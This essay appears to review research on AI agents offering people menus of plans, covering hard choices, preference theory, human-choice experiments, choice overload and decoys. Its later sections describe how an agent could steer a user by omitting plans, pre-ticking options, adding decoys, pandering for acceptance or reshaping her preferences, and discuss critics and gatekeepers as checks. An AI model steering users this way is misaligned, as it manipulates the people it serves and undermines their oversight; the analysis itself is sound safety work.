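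That conclusion doesn't follow from the conflict alone, for the reason Wang gives about Pareto fronts. Even if no definition is best in every respect, one may be better overall for a particular job. But Goodman is right that an algorithm can't run until someone has picked a definition, and that a developer who adopts one without deliberating has still made a choice. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, by Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2019), applies Chang's idea to groups. They want the people affected by a system to have ways to object while developers design, train and deploy it.

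Wang finds human review insufficient because many agents have to act too often or too quickly for it. A self-driving car might face several hard choices on a single journey. Handing each one to the driver would defeat the car's purpose and could cause an accident. The same is probably true of automated trading. An office move is different because the manager has weeks to decide. Wang agrees that the case for attending to hard choices is stronger when they are slow and infrequent. For fast decisions, people can choose a rule in advance, as they do with livers, but the rule will also apply to situations they didn't foresee.

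If nobody is available to decide, an agent can toss a coin or use a single set of weights. Wang doesn't count either as resolving the choice. To resolve it, an agent would have to come to prefer one option by deliberating, without learning new facts about the options. Sartre's student might do this by deciding what kind of person to be. Wang calls agents' inability to resolve choices this way the resolution problem, and thinks it would remain even if agents could recognise hard choices. Some systems can adjust their own reward models, but humans design the process and set its purpose.

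This standard depends on both what the agent can do and where that ability comes from. A student's upbringing also shapes how he revises his priorities, although Wang would answer that the student doesn't revise them to serve somebody else's purposes. Wang assumes that today's agents don't meet the standard and doesn't claim to prove it.

An agent that plans for someone else may have no reason to resolve the choice anyway, because if it deliberated and came to prefer D, the manager would still have no preference. Wang also warns that agents allowed to revise their objectives might drift away from human goals and become harder to interpret. The main possible benefit is that people could hold an agent accountable for a decision it had really made, which makes less sense for a coin toss. But Wang notes that most philosophers seem to doubt that an AI agent can be accountable at all.

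### When a larger menu is better, and when it is worse

If the manager can't rank A and D today but expects to be able to later, she may want to keep both available. Suppose she will learn next month whether the firm faces a budget cut, which would make w = 3/4, or a busy season, which would make w = 1/4. She thinks the two are equally likely.

| Plans kept available | Value after a budget cut | Value in a busy season | Average |
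|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8.00 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| B | 7.50 | 6.50 | 7.00 |
| D | 3.75 | 7.25 | 5.50 |
| A and D | 8.00 | 7.25 | 7.63 |

She should be willing to give up as much as 0.63 points to keep A and D available rather than commit to B now. In *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (1979), the economist David Kreps proved a result in the opposite direction, starting from a person's ranking of menus and assuming nothing about her future tastes. He assumed that she can rank all menus consistently and that extra options never make a menu worse. He also assumed that if some options add nothing to a menu, they still add nothing when the menu grows. In the example, B adds nothing to a menu of A and D, so it must also add nothing to a menu of A, C and D.

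Kreps proved that with a finite number of options, anyone who meets these conditions ranks menus as if she had a list S of possible future tastes:

V(M) = Σ max U(x, s)

The sum is over the tastes s in S, and the maximum is over the plans x on menu M. This is the expected utility of selection for a principal who makes no mistakes, except that the probabilities are included in U. So someone can rationally prefer a menu of two plans to either plan alone. But we can't tell from her ranking of menus how likely she thinks each taste is, because doubling the utilities for one taste has the same effect as doubling its probability.

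The theorem does not cover a manager who has no ranking of A and D now. Kreps assumes that she can rank every pair of menus, including a menu with only A and a menu with only D. The formula also applies only if she will know which plan she prefers when she has to choose. If A and D are still incommensurable next month, waiting may gain her nothing, because she may pick one as arbitrarily then as she would today.

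An extra plan can also make a menu worse. Someone who intends to eat a vegetarian meal may prefer a restaurant that doesn't serve hamburgers. In *Temptation and Self-Control* (2001), Gul and Pesendorfer represent such a person with two functions, u for what she thinks is best and v for what tempts her:

W(M) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y)

Both maxima are taken over the plans on the menu. She chooses the plan with the highest u + v. The cost of self-control is the temptation of the most tempting plan minus that of the plan she chooses.

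Suppose the manager's considered weight is w = 1/4, so that u is 7.25 for D and 4 for A, but a cheap move would please her boss. If the temptation v is 0.3 times the money saved, it is 3 for A and 0.6 for D. She still chooses D from a menu of both, but resisting A lowers the menu's value by 2.4, to 4.85. If v is 0.5 times the money saved, she gives in and chooses A, and the menu is worth 4. In both cases she would rather have a menu with only D, which is worth 7.25.

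Kreps assumes that combining two menus is never worse than having the better one alone, whereas Gul and Pesendorfer assume that it is never better. Someone who meets both conditions values every menu exactly as much as its best plan. An agent therefore has to know whether its principal is unsure of her future tastes or worried about temptation, and her choice from a menu may not show which. If she picks D from a menu of A and D, A may have been a useful option to keep or a temptation she had to resist. She reveals more if she can choose between menus, for example by asking the agent in advance to leave out the cheapest plan.

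### Preferences people form as they choose

Kreps's manager has tastes that she will discover later, and Gul and Pesendorfer's manager knows what she thinks is best. But psychologists have found that people's preferences can depend on how someone asks about them. In the 1970s, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit this finding by removing possible flaws from the psychologists' experiments. They reported the results in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979).

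Participants chose between pairs of bets with almost the same average payoff. In one pair, the safer bet had a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4 and otherwise lost $1. The long shot had an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16 and otherwise lost $1.50. They also stated the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. If participants had a settled ranking, they should have put the higher price on the bet they chose.

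In one group, 46 people faced six such pairs and played for real money. They chose the safer bet 99 times, but put a higher price on the long shot in 69 of those cases. They chose the long shot 174 times, and put a higher price on the safer bet in only 22 of those cases. If choosing and pricing had been equally error-prone ways to measure one settled ranking, the two kinds of reversal should have been about equally common. Real money didn't remove the effect. A group of 44 people with no money at stake reversed less often, in 71 of their 127 choices of the safer bet.

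Later work by Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman traced most such reversals to people setting too high a price on the long shot. One explanation is that a question about price draws attention to the amounts a bet might pay. Similarly, in the office move, if the agent asks the manager how much money D is worth to her, she may give more weight to money than if it asked her to choose between A and D.

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, whom Goodman quotes, trace the idea of preference construction to such evidence. Goodman thinks this evidence supports Chang because it suggests that a rational person may have no complete preference before she chooses. But a reversal differs from a commitment like the manager's to protecting staff time. She can give that commitment as her reason for choosing D, whereas few people who price a long shot highly have decided that large prizes should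 matter more when they set prices than when they choose.

Choosing can change a preference as well. In *Do Decisions Shape Preference?* (2010), Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan asked people to rate holiday destinations and then choose between pairs that supposedly flashed on a screen too quickly to read. No names had appeared, so the participants' existing preferences couldn't have guided their choices. They later gave higher ratings to the destinations they believed they had chosen. The effect didn't occur when a computer made the choice. Goodman mentions a study that found a similar effect in infants.

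This makes a principal's satisfaction weaker evidence that a menu helped her find what she wanted. If the manager picks A and is pleased with it a month later, she might have been just as pleased after picking D. The menu's author also has some influence over which preference the principal forms.

When the manager picks A over D, the agent should therefore conclude only that her weight is at least 7/15 if she has a single weight, or that the top of her range is at least 7/15 if she has a range of weights. In the second case, D may still suit her as well as A does. The agent can carry out A this time and keep D as an option for the next move. If she chooses D but later says that she would pay more for A, the agent can show her both answers and ask which one she wants to keep. She may settle on one and give a reason that still convinces her the next day. If she keeps changing her mind, the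 agent has no good basis for recording either answer as her preference.

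## Do people choose better from several plans than from one?

A menu helps the office manager only if she picks well from it. By the earlier calculation, if she picks the worse of two plans more than 20% of the time, the agent should carry out B instead of offering her a choice. Simulated users can't show how often real people make this mistake, because they follow rules that researchers wrote for them.

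To count mistakes, researchers need to know the right answer, so they usually give participants a made-up set of priorities or a task such as naming the object in a photograph. This measures how well people use what an agent shows them. When participants follow their own priorities, there is no right answer to check, so researchers ask which plan participants like or how satisfied they are. Only experiments of this second kind provide direct evidence about unsettled preferences.

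### Judging a plan with and without its rivals

Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020), in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, tested whether people can tell if a robot's plan suits a given set of priorities. The robot had to deliver a package across a building quickly, without hitting obstacles or intruding on private areas. Each participant received a cost profile that priced each objective in dollars, such as $1 for every second of travel. The participant then saw the robot's route on a map, with its expected time, collisions and intrusiveness, and had to say whether it was the best available route for that profile. The route was the best one in half the cases, and in the other half the robot had planned with different priorities.

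One group saw only this information. The other also saw an explanation that compared the route with one to three undominated alternatives, each better on one objective. It might say that another route would be five minutes shorter but would add 0.4 expected collisions, and that the robot had decided the time wasn't worth it. The planner finds each alternative by requiring a noticeable improvement on one objective while worsening the others as little as possible. An agent that had picked B for the office move would show the manager A, which is 2 points better on money and 4 points worse on staff time. It would also show her C or D, depending on how large an improvement in staff time it required.

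Sukkerd and colleagues recruited 106 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and excluded seven who miscalculated a plan's cost or failed an easy question. That left 49 people without the explanation and 50 with it, who each judged three routes. The explanation multiplied the odds of a correct judgement by 3.8 (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 7.1). The paper's statistical model implies these rates for a typical participant and question:

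| Robot's route | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Best for the profile | 68% | 89% |
| Not the best | 44% | 75% |

People without the explanation accepted 68% of the routes that were best and 56% of those that weren't. They could barely tell the two apart, yet their confidence averaged about 2.8 on a scale from 0 to 4 in both cases. The explanation raised confidence by 0.42 points (0.09 to 0.74).

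This is good evidence that people struggle to judge a plan when they can't see what else was possible. It is weaker evidence that the robot's explanation helped, because the group that read it also saw the alternative routes. Participants had a price for each objective and a calculator, so they could add up the cost of every route, and that may have been enough. The office manager has no such price list. Seeing alternatives might help her work out what a point of staff time is worth to her, but the experiment couldn't test that because it gave participants the prices.

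### Letting the agent narrow the choice

An agent can also remove the options it rates as poor and leave the person to choose among the rest. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* with 1,600 people, who each played ten rounds of a forest-fire game. The forest is a grid of 100 squares. At each step, the player puts out the fire on one burning square, and the fire may then spread from the other burning squares to neighbouring ones.

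An AI trained on the game rates every burning square, and the system rescales the ratings so that the best is 1 and the worst is 0. The player may choose only squares rated within a margin ε of the best. If four squares are rated 1, 0.95, 0.7 and 0, a margin of 0.1 leaves the first two. A margin of 0 forces the player to follow the AI, and a margin of 1 allows any burning square. The system also adds a little randomness to the ratings, which makes average performance change gradually with ε. An algorithm can therefore find a good margin by testing a few values, then testing more near the best ones.

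Players did best with a margin of about 0.1. At that margin, they did about 30% better than players with a free choice, measured by how much forest caught fire, and 2.3% better than the AI alone. Since the margin can be set to 0 or 1, the best margin can't do worse on average than either the AI or the unaided player, so only the size of the gain is informative. The 2.3% gain is statistically significant (p = 0.01), but Straitouri and colleagues used the same games to choose the best margin and to measure its advantage, which tends to exaggerate a small lead. They also call the game a toy problem and say that other tasks need testing. No group was shown the AI's top choice as a recommendation they could reject, so the experiment doesn't compare a menu with ordinary advice.

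### One suggestion or several

Experiments with prediction sets come closer to that comparison. A prediction set is a list of answers that a model considers plausible. In conformal prediction, the usual way to build one, the developer picks an acceptable error rate α and sets a threshold so that:

P(the right answer is in the set) ≥ 1 − α

Suppose α is 5% and, in 95% of past cases, the model gave the right answer a probability of at least 0.08. For a new case, the set contains every answer with a probability of at least 0.08. That may be one answer if the model gives it nearly all the probability, or a dozen if the probability is spread evenly among them. The 95% guarantee holds on average over cases that resemble the past ones.

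In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) ran a trial with 450 people and registered their main comparisons in advance. Participants identified objects in photographs shown for about a fifth of a second, emotions in online comments, or types of name in sentences. For each task, one group had no help, another always saw a model's three most likely answers, and a third saw conformal sets, which were about as likely to contain the right answer but averaged only 1.7 to 2.5 answers.

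People with conformal sets were more accurate than people with three answers on all three tasks, and more accurate than people with no help. On the emotions task, accuracy was 59% with conformal sets and 55% with three answers. The advantage was largest when the set contained a single answer, so part of the benefit of varying the number of answers came from sometimes offering only one. When Cresswell and colleagues increased the average set size on the emotions task from 2.5 answers to 2.8, accuracy fell to 57%.

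The model alone would still have done better on two of the tasks. Its first answer was right 67% of the time on emotions. People beat the model on photographs even without help. Its sets tended to make people less accurate than they were without help when the model was especially poor at recognising an object, such as a battery or a blanket.

Unlike the other experiments, *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024) compares a single suggestion with several. In the study, 599 people each labelled 16 images, choosing from 1,000 possible labels and earning a bonus for each correct one. Participants could search for a label that the model hadn't suggested.

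| What participants saw | Correct labels |
|---|---|
| No suggestions | 41% |
| One suggestion | 63% |
| Ten suggestions | 64% |
| A conformal set | 66% |

The first suggestion added 22 percentage points, and replacing it with a set added only 3 more. Even that small advantage depends on the mix of images. The researchers had distorted three quarters of them with effects such as blur and snow, and chose half to be hard for the model. On this mix, the model's first suggestion was right about 58% of the time, compared with 82.5% on ordinary images. The averages also hide large differences between kinds of image:

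| Images | One suggestion | Ten suggestions | Conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, distorted | 90% | 86% | 80% |
| Hard, undistorted, sets of about 8 labels | 56% | 65% | 74% |
| Hard, distorted, sets of about 30 labels | 17% | 36% | 45% |
| Hard, distorted, sets of about 91 labels | 41% | 30% | 51% |

Extra labels gave people more chances to pick a wrong one when the model's first suggestion was right, but people needed the alternatives when it was wrong. In the third row, the single suggestion was wrong for every image, and people who saw it did worse than people with no help, who labelled 24% correctly. In the last row, people with no help and people with sets both labelled about 52% correctly, so reading 91 labels did not improve accuracy.

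Long lists also led people to overlook good answers. On hard, undistorted images, accuracy with conformal sets fell from 74% when the sets averaged about 8 labels to 53% when they averaged about 51. When people answered wrongly on undistorted images of any difficulty, the right label had been displayed 60% of the time for those given sets and 80% of the time for those given ten suggestions. Seeing several labels can also stop people from looking further, even when the best option isn't among them. About 60% of people who saw a single suggestion described searching for a better match, compared with fewer than 30% in the groups that saw several labels.

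Restricting people to the menu can make their choices more accurate. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023) collected about 194,000 answers from 2,751 people, who sorted images into 16 categories. People alone were right 76% of the time and the model 85%. Some participants had to choose from a set of categories suggested by the model, while others could also answer "Other" and pick any category. The restricted group was more accurate across the whole range of useful settings. People who rejected the set must therefore have lost more accuracy by leaving it when it contained the right answer than they gained by leaving it when it didn't. When the set contained the right answer, people were also more accurate with a smaller set than a larger one, unless the images were very easy.

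That result shouldn't carry over to the office move. The model was better than the participants at identifying what was in the pictures, but the manager may know better than her agent what she wants. If the agent wrongly assumes a weighted sum and leaves out C, she needs to be able to ask for it.

A prediction set also doesn't show how likely each answer in it is, which people need to know to choose one. They know only that 95% of sets contain the right answer. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that the best way to use a set isn't fully defined. A menu of plans can at least show how each plan scores on money and time, so the manager can compare them.

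### When more options hurt

Psychologists call it choice overload when a larger range of options makes people less willing to choose or less satisfied with what they chose. In the best-known experiment, published by Iyengar and Lepper in 2000, shoppers could taste jams at a table in a grocery store. Of the people who stopped, 30% went on to buy a jam when the table held 6 kinds, but only 3% did when it held 24.

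Later experiments often failed to find choice overload. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) combined 63 comparisons from 50 published and unpublished experiments, with 5,036 participants in total. The average effect was almost exactly zero, but results varied a great deal between studies. Several conditions seemed to matter, but none reliably produced overload. According to a summary in Science 2.0, *too many choices not so fast psychologists say*, more options tended to help people who already had clear preferences.

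Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman reached a different conclusion in *Choice Overload* (2015), a meta-analysis of 99 observations from 7,202 people. They found that larger ranges were more likely to cause overload under four conditions:

- the decision is difficult, for example because time is short
- the options are hard to compare, as when none is clearly best
- people are unsure of their preferences
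- people want to make the choice with little effort

Once they took these conditions into account, the overall effect of a larger range was significant.

The two meta-analyses differ mainly in how they treated variation between studies. The average effect can be zero even when the size of the range matters to everyone, for example if a larger range makes half the participants less satisfied and the other half equally more satisfied. Scheibehenne and colleagues found no general tendency towards overload, while Chernev and colleagues tried to predict when it happens. But many experiments in this field set out to show that a particular condition causes overload, and successful demonstrations are easier to publish. The four conditions may therefore look more dependable in the literature than they are.

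In *What Moderates the Too-Much-Choice Effect?*, Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd tested several possible conditions for the effect in three studies with 598 participants. Only having to justify the choice made a difference.

A principal who is unsure what she wants is probably prone to choice overload. If she is an office manager, she may also have to justify her decision to her boss. Once the agent has removed the dominated plans, she has only the difficult comparisons left to make.

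Overload experiments, though, typically compare a handful of options with two dozen or more. They give the agent a reason not to show the manager a Pareto front with a million plans, or even thirty, but they are little help in deciding whether to show her three plans or one. People in every group also chose for themselves, rather than receiving a jam that an agent had picked for them.

### Choosing by one's own priorities

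Of the planning experiments described so far, the one by Chen and colleagues comes closest to the office manager's situation, because participants stated their own priorities for a delivery robot. They didn't clearly prefer a plan with open choices to a single route. However, they rated plans based on their priorities as more accurate and more satisfying than arbitrary ones, and preferred them in 71%, 59% and 60% of choices on the three maps. Since about four in ten choices on two of the maps went to the arbitrary plan, either the stated priorities were only a rough guide to what people wanted or people found the routes hard to judge.

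*The Basic B*** Effect* (2025) compares the choices people make with those an agent makes for them. In one study, 348 people made more than 10,000 choices of films, books and podcasts on a website that resembled a recommendation service. Language-model agents then chose from the same lists of 150 options. One agent had no information about the person, and another had a 20-line summary of the person's past conversations with ChatGPT. The paper reports that using such agents makes choices less distinctive and less diverse. An agent that always carries out the plan it ranks highest could also give many people similar plans. But a popular film may suit someone as well as an obscure one, so less variety doesn't by itself mean that people got something worse.

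Professionals have chosen from Pareto fronts in real decisions, including in radiotherapy, where a dose strong enough to destroy a tumour can also harm healthy organs nearby. Traditionally, a planner guesses how much weight to give the tumour and each organ, runs an optimiser and shows the result to a doctor, who may send it back. With a newer method, software first computes a range of undominated plans. The doctor then uses sliders to move along the front and see how protecting one organ changes the dose elsewhere.

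Craft, Hong and colleagues (2012) compared the two methods in *Improved Planning Time and Plan Quality Through Multicriteria Optimization for Intensity-Modulated Radiotherapy*. They planned treatment both ways for ten patients at Massachusetts General Hospital, five with brain tumours and five with pancreatic cancer. Average planning time fell from 135 minutes to 12. The doctor's part of that time rose from about 5 minutes to 9, because the doctor now chose the plan. Three weeks later, the treating doctor compared each patient's two plans without knowing which was which, and judged the plan from the front better in all ten cases.

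That result is striking for such a small study, and the doctors were using their own professional judgement, not an assigned cost profile. But they had picked the plans from the front themselves, so those plans were likely to match their priorities. All ten patients received the conventional plan, so the study couldn't compare the effects on their health. The study also compared the front only with trial and error, which is slow and may stop at a dominated plan. A tougher comparison would be with a computer that learned the doctors' usual trade-offs and proposed one plan. If that plan was undominated, a doctor could gain from the sliders only if they wanted a different trade-off for that patient.

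Bertsimas and colleagues likewise left policymakers to choose among undominated rules for allocating donated livers, each with a different balance between fairness and transport distance. Their work doesn't test whether policymakers choose better from several rules than when given one recommendation, because no comparable group received only a recommendation. Such a test would also need a measure of success that patients, surgeons and hospitals could accept, and they disagree about how much weight to give fairness.

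## Can the writer of a menu steer the choice?

Suppose the company that runs the office manager's agent earns a commission from the removal firm in plan A. The agent can steer the manager towards A without lying, by choosing which plans and objectives she sees, which plan comes first or what scores she reads. Some of these choices can mislead her even when the agent has no interest of its own.

### What the menu leaves out and what it puts first

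If every weight w on money is equally likely, a manager who sees A, B and D picks A one time in three. If the agent leaves out B, managers with w between 7/15 and 2/3 switch from B to A, and A's share rises to 53%. The manager loses 0.20 points on average. She would find it hard to object, because an honest agent would also show the pair A and D to save her reading time, and she can't tell from the menu why B is missing. She may not look for B, since seeing several options can stop people from searching further, as in the image-labelling experiment.

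Leaving out an objective can remove plans as well. Suppose the agent could also score how safely each plan moves the firm's servers, and the scores are 3 for A, 4 for B and C, 5 for D and 10 for E. No plan now dominates E. If the three objectives count equally, E is the best plan, with a total of 19 against 18 for B. An agent that scores only money and staff time can calculate everything correctly and still discard E before the manager sees it.

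The agent may also tick one plan in advance. Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of managers accept the ticked plan without reading further. Ticking A on a menu of A, B and D then raises its share from 33% to 53%, as much as leaving out B does. But managers lose 0.55 points on average, compared with 0.20 when B is left out, because some of those moved to A would have been far better off with D. If the agent ticked B instead, they would lose 0.25. The agent can leave every box empty, but it has to list the plans in some order. Shuffling the plans for each manager keeps the order from favouring one plan overall, though each manager still reads some plan first.

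### Adding a plan nobody should pick

An agent can also steer by adding a bad plan. Suppose the menu has only A (10, 2) and C (5, 7), and the agent adds E (4, 5). C beats E on both objectives, but A doesn't, because E keeps more staff time than A. Adding E can make C look better, even though nobody should pick E and so it shouldn't affect the choice between A and C. Psychologists call this the attraction effect, and E is the decoy.

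In *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, Huber, Payne and Puto (1982) first demonstrated the decoy effect with 153 business students. The students made imaginary choices between cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, camera film and television sets, each described by two attributes. In one choice, a six-pack of beer cost $1.80 and had a quality rating of 50, and another cost $2.60 and had a rating of 70. Some students also saw a decoy that only the first beer dominated. On average across the products, adding a decoy raised the share of students who chose the option that dominated it by 9.2 percentage points, although only about 2% of choices went to the decoy.

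The size of the effect depended on where the decoy stood:

| Decoy | Example for the $1.80 beer | Average gain for the favoured option |
|---|---|---|
| Worse only where the favoured option is already behind | $1.80, quality 40 or 30 | 13 points |
| Worse on both attributes | $2.20, quality 40 | 8 points |
| Worse only where the favoured option is ahead | $2.20, quality 50 | 4 points (not significant) |

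E belongs in the second row, since it does worse than C on both money and staff time.

One explanation is that a decoy stretches the scale. With E on the menu, C no longer saves the least money, so its gap to A may seem smaller. But a beer with a quality of 30 had no more effect than one with 40, so stretching can't fully explain the effect. Huber and colleagues also suggest that people favour easy comparisons, and C is easier to compare with E than with A. When 93 of the students repeated the choices two weeks later without decoys, the difference was much smaller, 56% with the decoy against 53% without. The researchers think many students repeated their earlier answers.

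Later attempts to find the effect had mixed results. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, ran 38 studies and concluded that the effect depends on how people see the options. In some of them, they offered the same choices in two formats:

| Choice | Format | Share without decoy | Share with decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riskier of two gambles | Chance of winning as a percentage | 14% | 28% |
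| Riskier of two gambles | Chance of winning as part of a wheel | 24% | 26% |
| Cheaper of two televisions | Picture quality as a rating | 33% | 57% |
| Cheaper of two televisions | Picture quality as a photograph | 53% | 35% |

The fall in the last row was not quite statistically significant, and a repeat with about 4,000 web users found a decoy effect with ratings but not with photographs. Across the project, the decoy worked in four of five studies that used only numbers and in two of five that combined numbers with pictures or descriptions. It worked in none of the 27 studies in which people could see, taste or otherwise experience at least one attribute. In one of those, adding a bottled water with a disgusting name cut the share of people choosing the water it resembled from 70% to 52%.

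Defenders of the effect answer that it occurs only when people have no strong prior preference and notice that one option dominates the decoy. Both conditions are likely to hold when an agent shows an undecided manager a short table of scores, which is also the format in which Frederick and colleagues usually found the effect. Switching to bar charts may not prevent the effect, since *Preferential attraction effects with visual stimuli* (2023) also found a large effect when graphics replaced the numbers, although it disappeared with the wheel of fortune.

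An effect of 8 percentage points would raise C's share against A from 50% to 58%. If the managers who switch are those closest to a tie, with w between 0.50 and 0.58, they lose 0.4 points each, or about 0.03 averaged over all managers. Leaving out B causes a loss six times as large. But a manager who has no ranking of A and C loses nothing by her own standards, whichever she picks, so the calculation includes no harm to her even though the agent has in effect decided for her.

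Removing dominated plans eliminates E, but not every decoy. A plan worth (2.1, 8) saves slightly more money than D but keeps one point less of staff time. No plan dominates it, so it would stay on the menu and could still make D look good. The cheap television in the experiment was a similar decoy. It cost $11 less than the next one but had a much worse picture. An agent could remove the (2.1, 8) plan by keeping only plans that some weighted sum ranks first, but that would also remove C.

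### Scores that look too good

Even an agent that shows every plan it should can unintentionally overstate their scores. Suppose it compares a hundred plans whose true values average 6, with a standard deviation of 1. Its estimates are right on average, but each has a random error, also with a standard deviation of 1. If values and errors follow a normal distribution, the plan with the highest estimate will appear to be worth about 9.5. Its true value will average about 7.8, because the agent picked it partly for being good and partly for having an error in its favor. If another plan is known to be worth exactly 8, the agent will wrongly rank it lower.

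Smith and Winkler (2006) named this problem in *The Optimizer's Curse*. The problem grows with the number of plans, so a more thorough search produces more inflated scores.

Showing the whole Pareto front instead of one winner can still give the manager scores that are too high. Suppose ten plans are all worth (5, 5), and the agent's estimate of each score is independently equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. There is a 94% chance that at least one plan appears to be worth (6, 6). The estimated front then contains only such plans, so every score on the manager's menu is too high.

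The same bias affects fronts with real trade-offs. Raising the estimate of one of a plan's scores can put the plan on the front but can never remove it. Plans with overestimated scores are therefore more likely to be on the front. If the errors are independent and average zero before the search, the estimated scores of each plan that reaches the front will on average be too high, or at best accurate, on every objective.

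The agent can correct for this by pulling its estimates towards the average. In the first example, values and errors vary equally, so the agent should move its estimate of 9.5 halfway towards the average of 6, which gives about 7.8. The correction is larger for plans that the agent knows less about, so it can change the ranking as well as the scores. But the agent needs a good idea of how large the errors are.

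The agent can also test the plans on its menu again and show only the new scores. The errors in these scores didn't affect which plans made the menu, so they don't favour any of them. Choosing among the plans by their new scores brings back a smaller version of the bias. Repeating a simulation also doesn't correct mistakes in the simulator, such as leaving out rush-hour traffic.

### An adviser that needs a yes

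Suppose now that the agent agrees with the manager about which move is best, but earns nothing if she stays in her present office. Che, Dessein and Kartik (2013) study this kind of conflict in *Pandering to Persuade*. In their model, an adviser knows how good each project is, and the decision-maker doesn't. The adviser can recommend any project without penalty, and the decision-maker can accept the recommendation or reject every project. Both rank the projects the same way, but the adviser ignores the value to the decision-maker of rejecting them all.

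Suppose that in the office move, staying put is worth 7 to the manager. Moving with an established firm is worth either 9 or 5 to her, and moving with a new firm is worth either 7.5 or 6. The four combinations are equally likely, and only the agent knows which is true. The agent earns the value of the move if she accepts and zero if she doesn't.

| Established firm | New firm | Better firm |
|---|---|---|
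| 9 | 7.5 | Established |
| 9 | 6 | Established |
| 5 | 7.5 | New |
| 5 | 6 | New |

If the agent always recommended the better firm, a recommendation of the established firm would be worth 9. A recommendation of the new one would be worth 6.75 on average, so the manager would turn it down and stay where she is. But if she always turned down the new firm, the agent would recommend the established one every time, and she would learn nothing from its advice.

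In equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its behaviour, she always accepts the established firm and accepts the new one five times in six. When the established firm is worth 5 and the new one 6, the agent expects 5 from recommending either, and it recommends each half the time. Otherwise it recommends the better firm. When it recommends the new firm, that firm is worth exactly 7 on average, so she has no reason to change her behaviour either.

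The manager averages 7.75, compared with 7 if she had no advice and 8 if the agent always recommended the better firm. In one case in eight, she hires the established firm for a move worth 5 when both she and the agent would have done better with the new one. Che, Dessein and Kartik call this pandering. The adviser favours whichever project looks better when recommended, because that recommendation is more likely to be accepted. If turning everything down is attractive enough, the adviser's recommendations become worthless.

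The manager can't detect this conflict by comparing her ranking of the firms with the agent's, because the rankings agree. The conflict disappears if the agent's reward fully accounts for the value of staying put. A developer who rewards an agent each time a user accepts a plan creates the same incentive as a sales commission.

### Changing what the person wants

An agent rewarded by the manager's approval can also raise its reward by changing her preferences. Suppose her weight on money is 1/4, so D is worth 7.25 to her and A only 4. If the agent's reward is the score she gives the move afterwards, the most it can get by planning well is 7.25. If it can first persuade her that only money matters, she will give A a score of 10.

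Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They extend the Markov decision process so that a person's reward function can change during the task, partly because of what the AI does. They show that training methods which treat preferences as fixed can reward an AI for influencing people in ways they wouldn't want. Limiting how far ahead the AI plans can reduce this incentive, because the AI gains less from changes whose benefits come later, but they consider this limit only a partial solution.

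It is also hard to say which preferences should count. Moving the manager to A loses 3.25 points by her old weight but gains 8 by her new one, because she would now value D at only 2. Using her old weight would protect her from manipulation, but it would also ignore anything she learned from the move, such as how little her staff minded the disruption. Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of what it means to serve someone whose preferences change, and find that each either allows unwanted influence or is too cautious. Their argument shows what an incentive can lead to, not how often deployed agents respond to it. And because people form their preferences partly as they choose, an agent that offers a menu still has some influence on them.

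### Who checks the menu?

One remedy is to divide the work into separate roles. Eric Drexler, writing at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, proposes an "open agency" in which several AI models suggest plans, independent critics help people choose between them, and other systems carry out the chosen plan in small steps with fixed budgets. Further systems monitor the results and guide revisions. In his example of travel planning, the final step is limited to making reservations. He accepts that a single agent may be better for narrow, fast tasks such as driving. The same powerful model could fill several of the roles.

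If the agent that finds the plans earns a commission on A, a critic that earns none has no reason to hide B. Independent critics can also supply the fresh estimates that correct for lucky errors. But much depends on how independent they are. If each of three planners has a 20% chance of missing B, the chance that all three miss it is 0.8% when their mistakes are unrelated and 20% when they always make the same ones. Three copies of one model may be closer to the second case. Whoever turns the suggestions into a short menu can still leave things out. Drexler supports his proposal with arguments rather than experiments.

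The agent could also state how thorough its search was. With a menu of A and D, it could tell the manager that the plans it left out would improve her result by at most 1.2 points, whatever weights she gives the objectives. She could then decide whether to ask for more plans. An auditor could verify this figure by solving the problem for a few weights, as optimistic linear support does. But the figure holds only if utility is a weighted sum and the scores are correct, and it covers only the objectives the agent has scored.

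Proving that the agent left out a useful plan is easier than proving that its search was complete. A critic needs only to produce B, and anyone can check that a manager with w = 1/2 would prefer it to both A and D. The manager can look for gaps herself by asking for the cheapest plan that keeps at least 6 points of staff time. If the agent replies with B, she knows the menu was incomplete. If it replies with D, it may still be hiding B, so she needs someone else to run the search.

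Finally, the manager can add an objective. If she asks about the servers, the agent has to rescore all the plans it considered, not just A, B and D, because the best plan for her may be E, which it had already discarded. But she has to think of the servers before she can ask about them. To help people notice missing objectives, davidad suggests in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* that AI services look for outcomes that meet everything people have asked for so far but that they would probably hate. If the manager saw a cheap, quick move that left the servers in an unlocked van overnight, she would soon name the missing objective.

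### When the choice belongs to many people

David Dalrymple, who wrote that post, later designed Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the British research funding agency ARIA. It originally aimed to build a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI system act only when there was strong mathematical evidence that it would stay within agreed limits. People therefore have to agree on the limits, including how much risk is acceptable. In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) wanted the programme to develop ways for diverse groups to deliberate about these limits and decide whether to go ahead with each new system. He acknowledged a substantial risk that the limits would not reflect the views of everyone affected.

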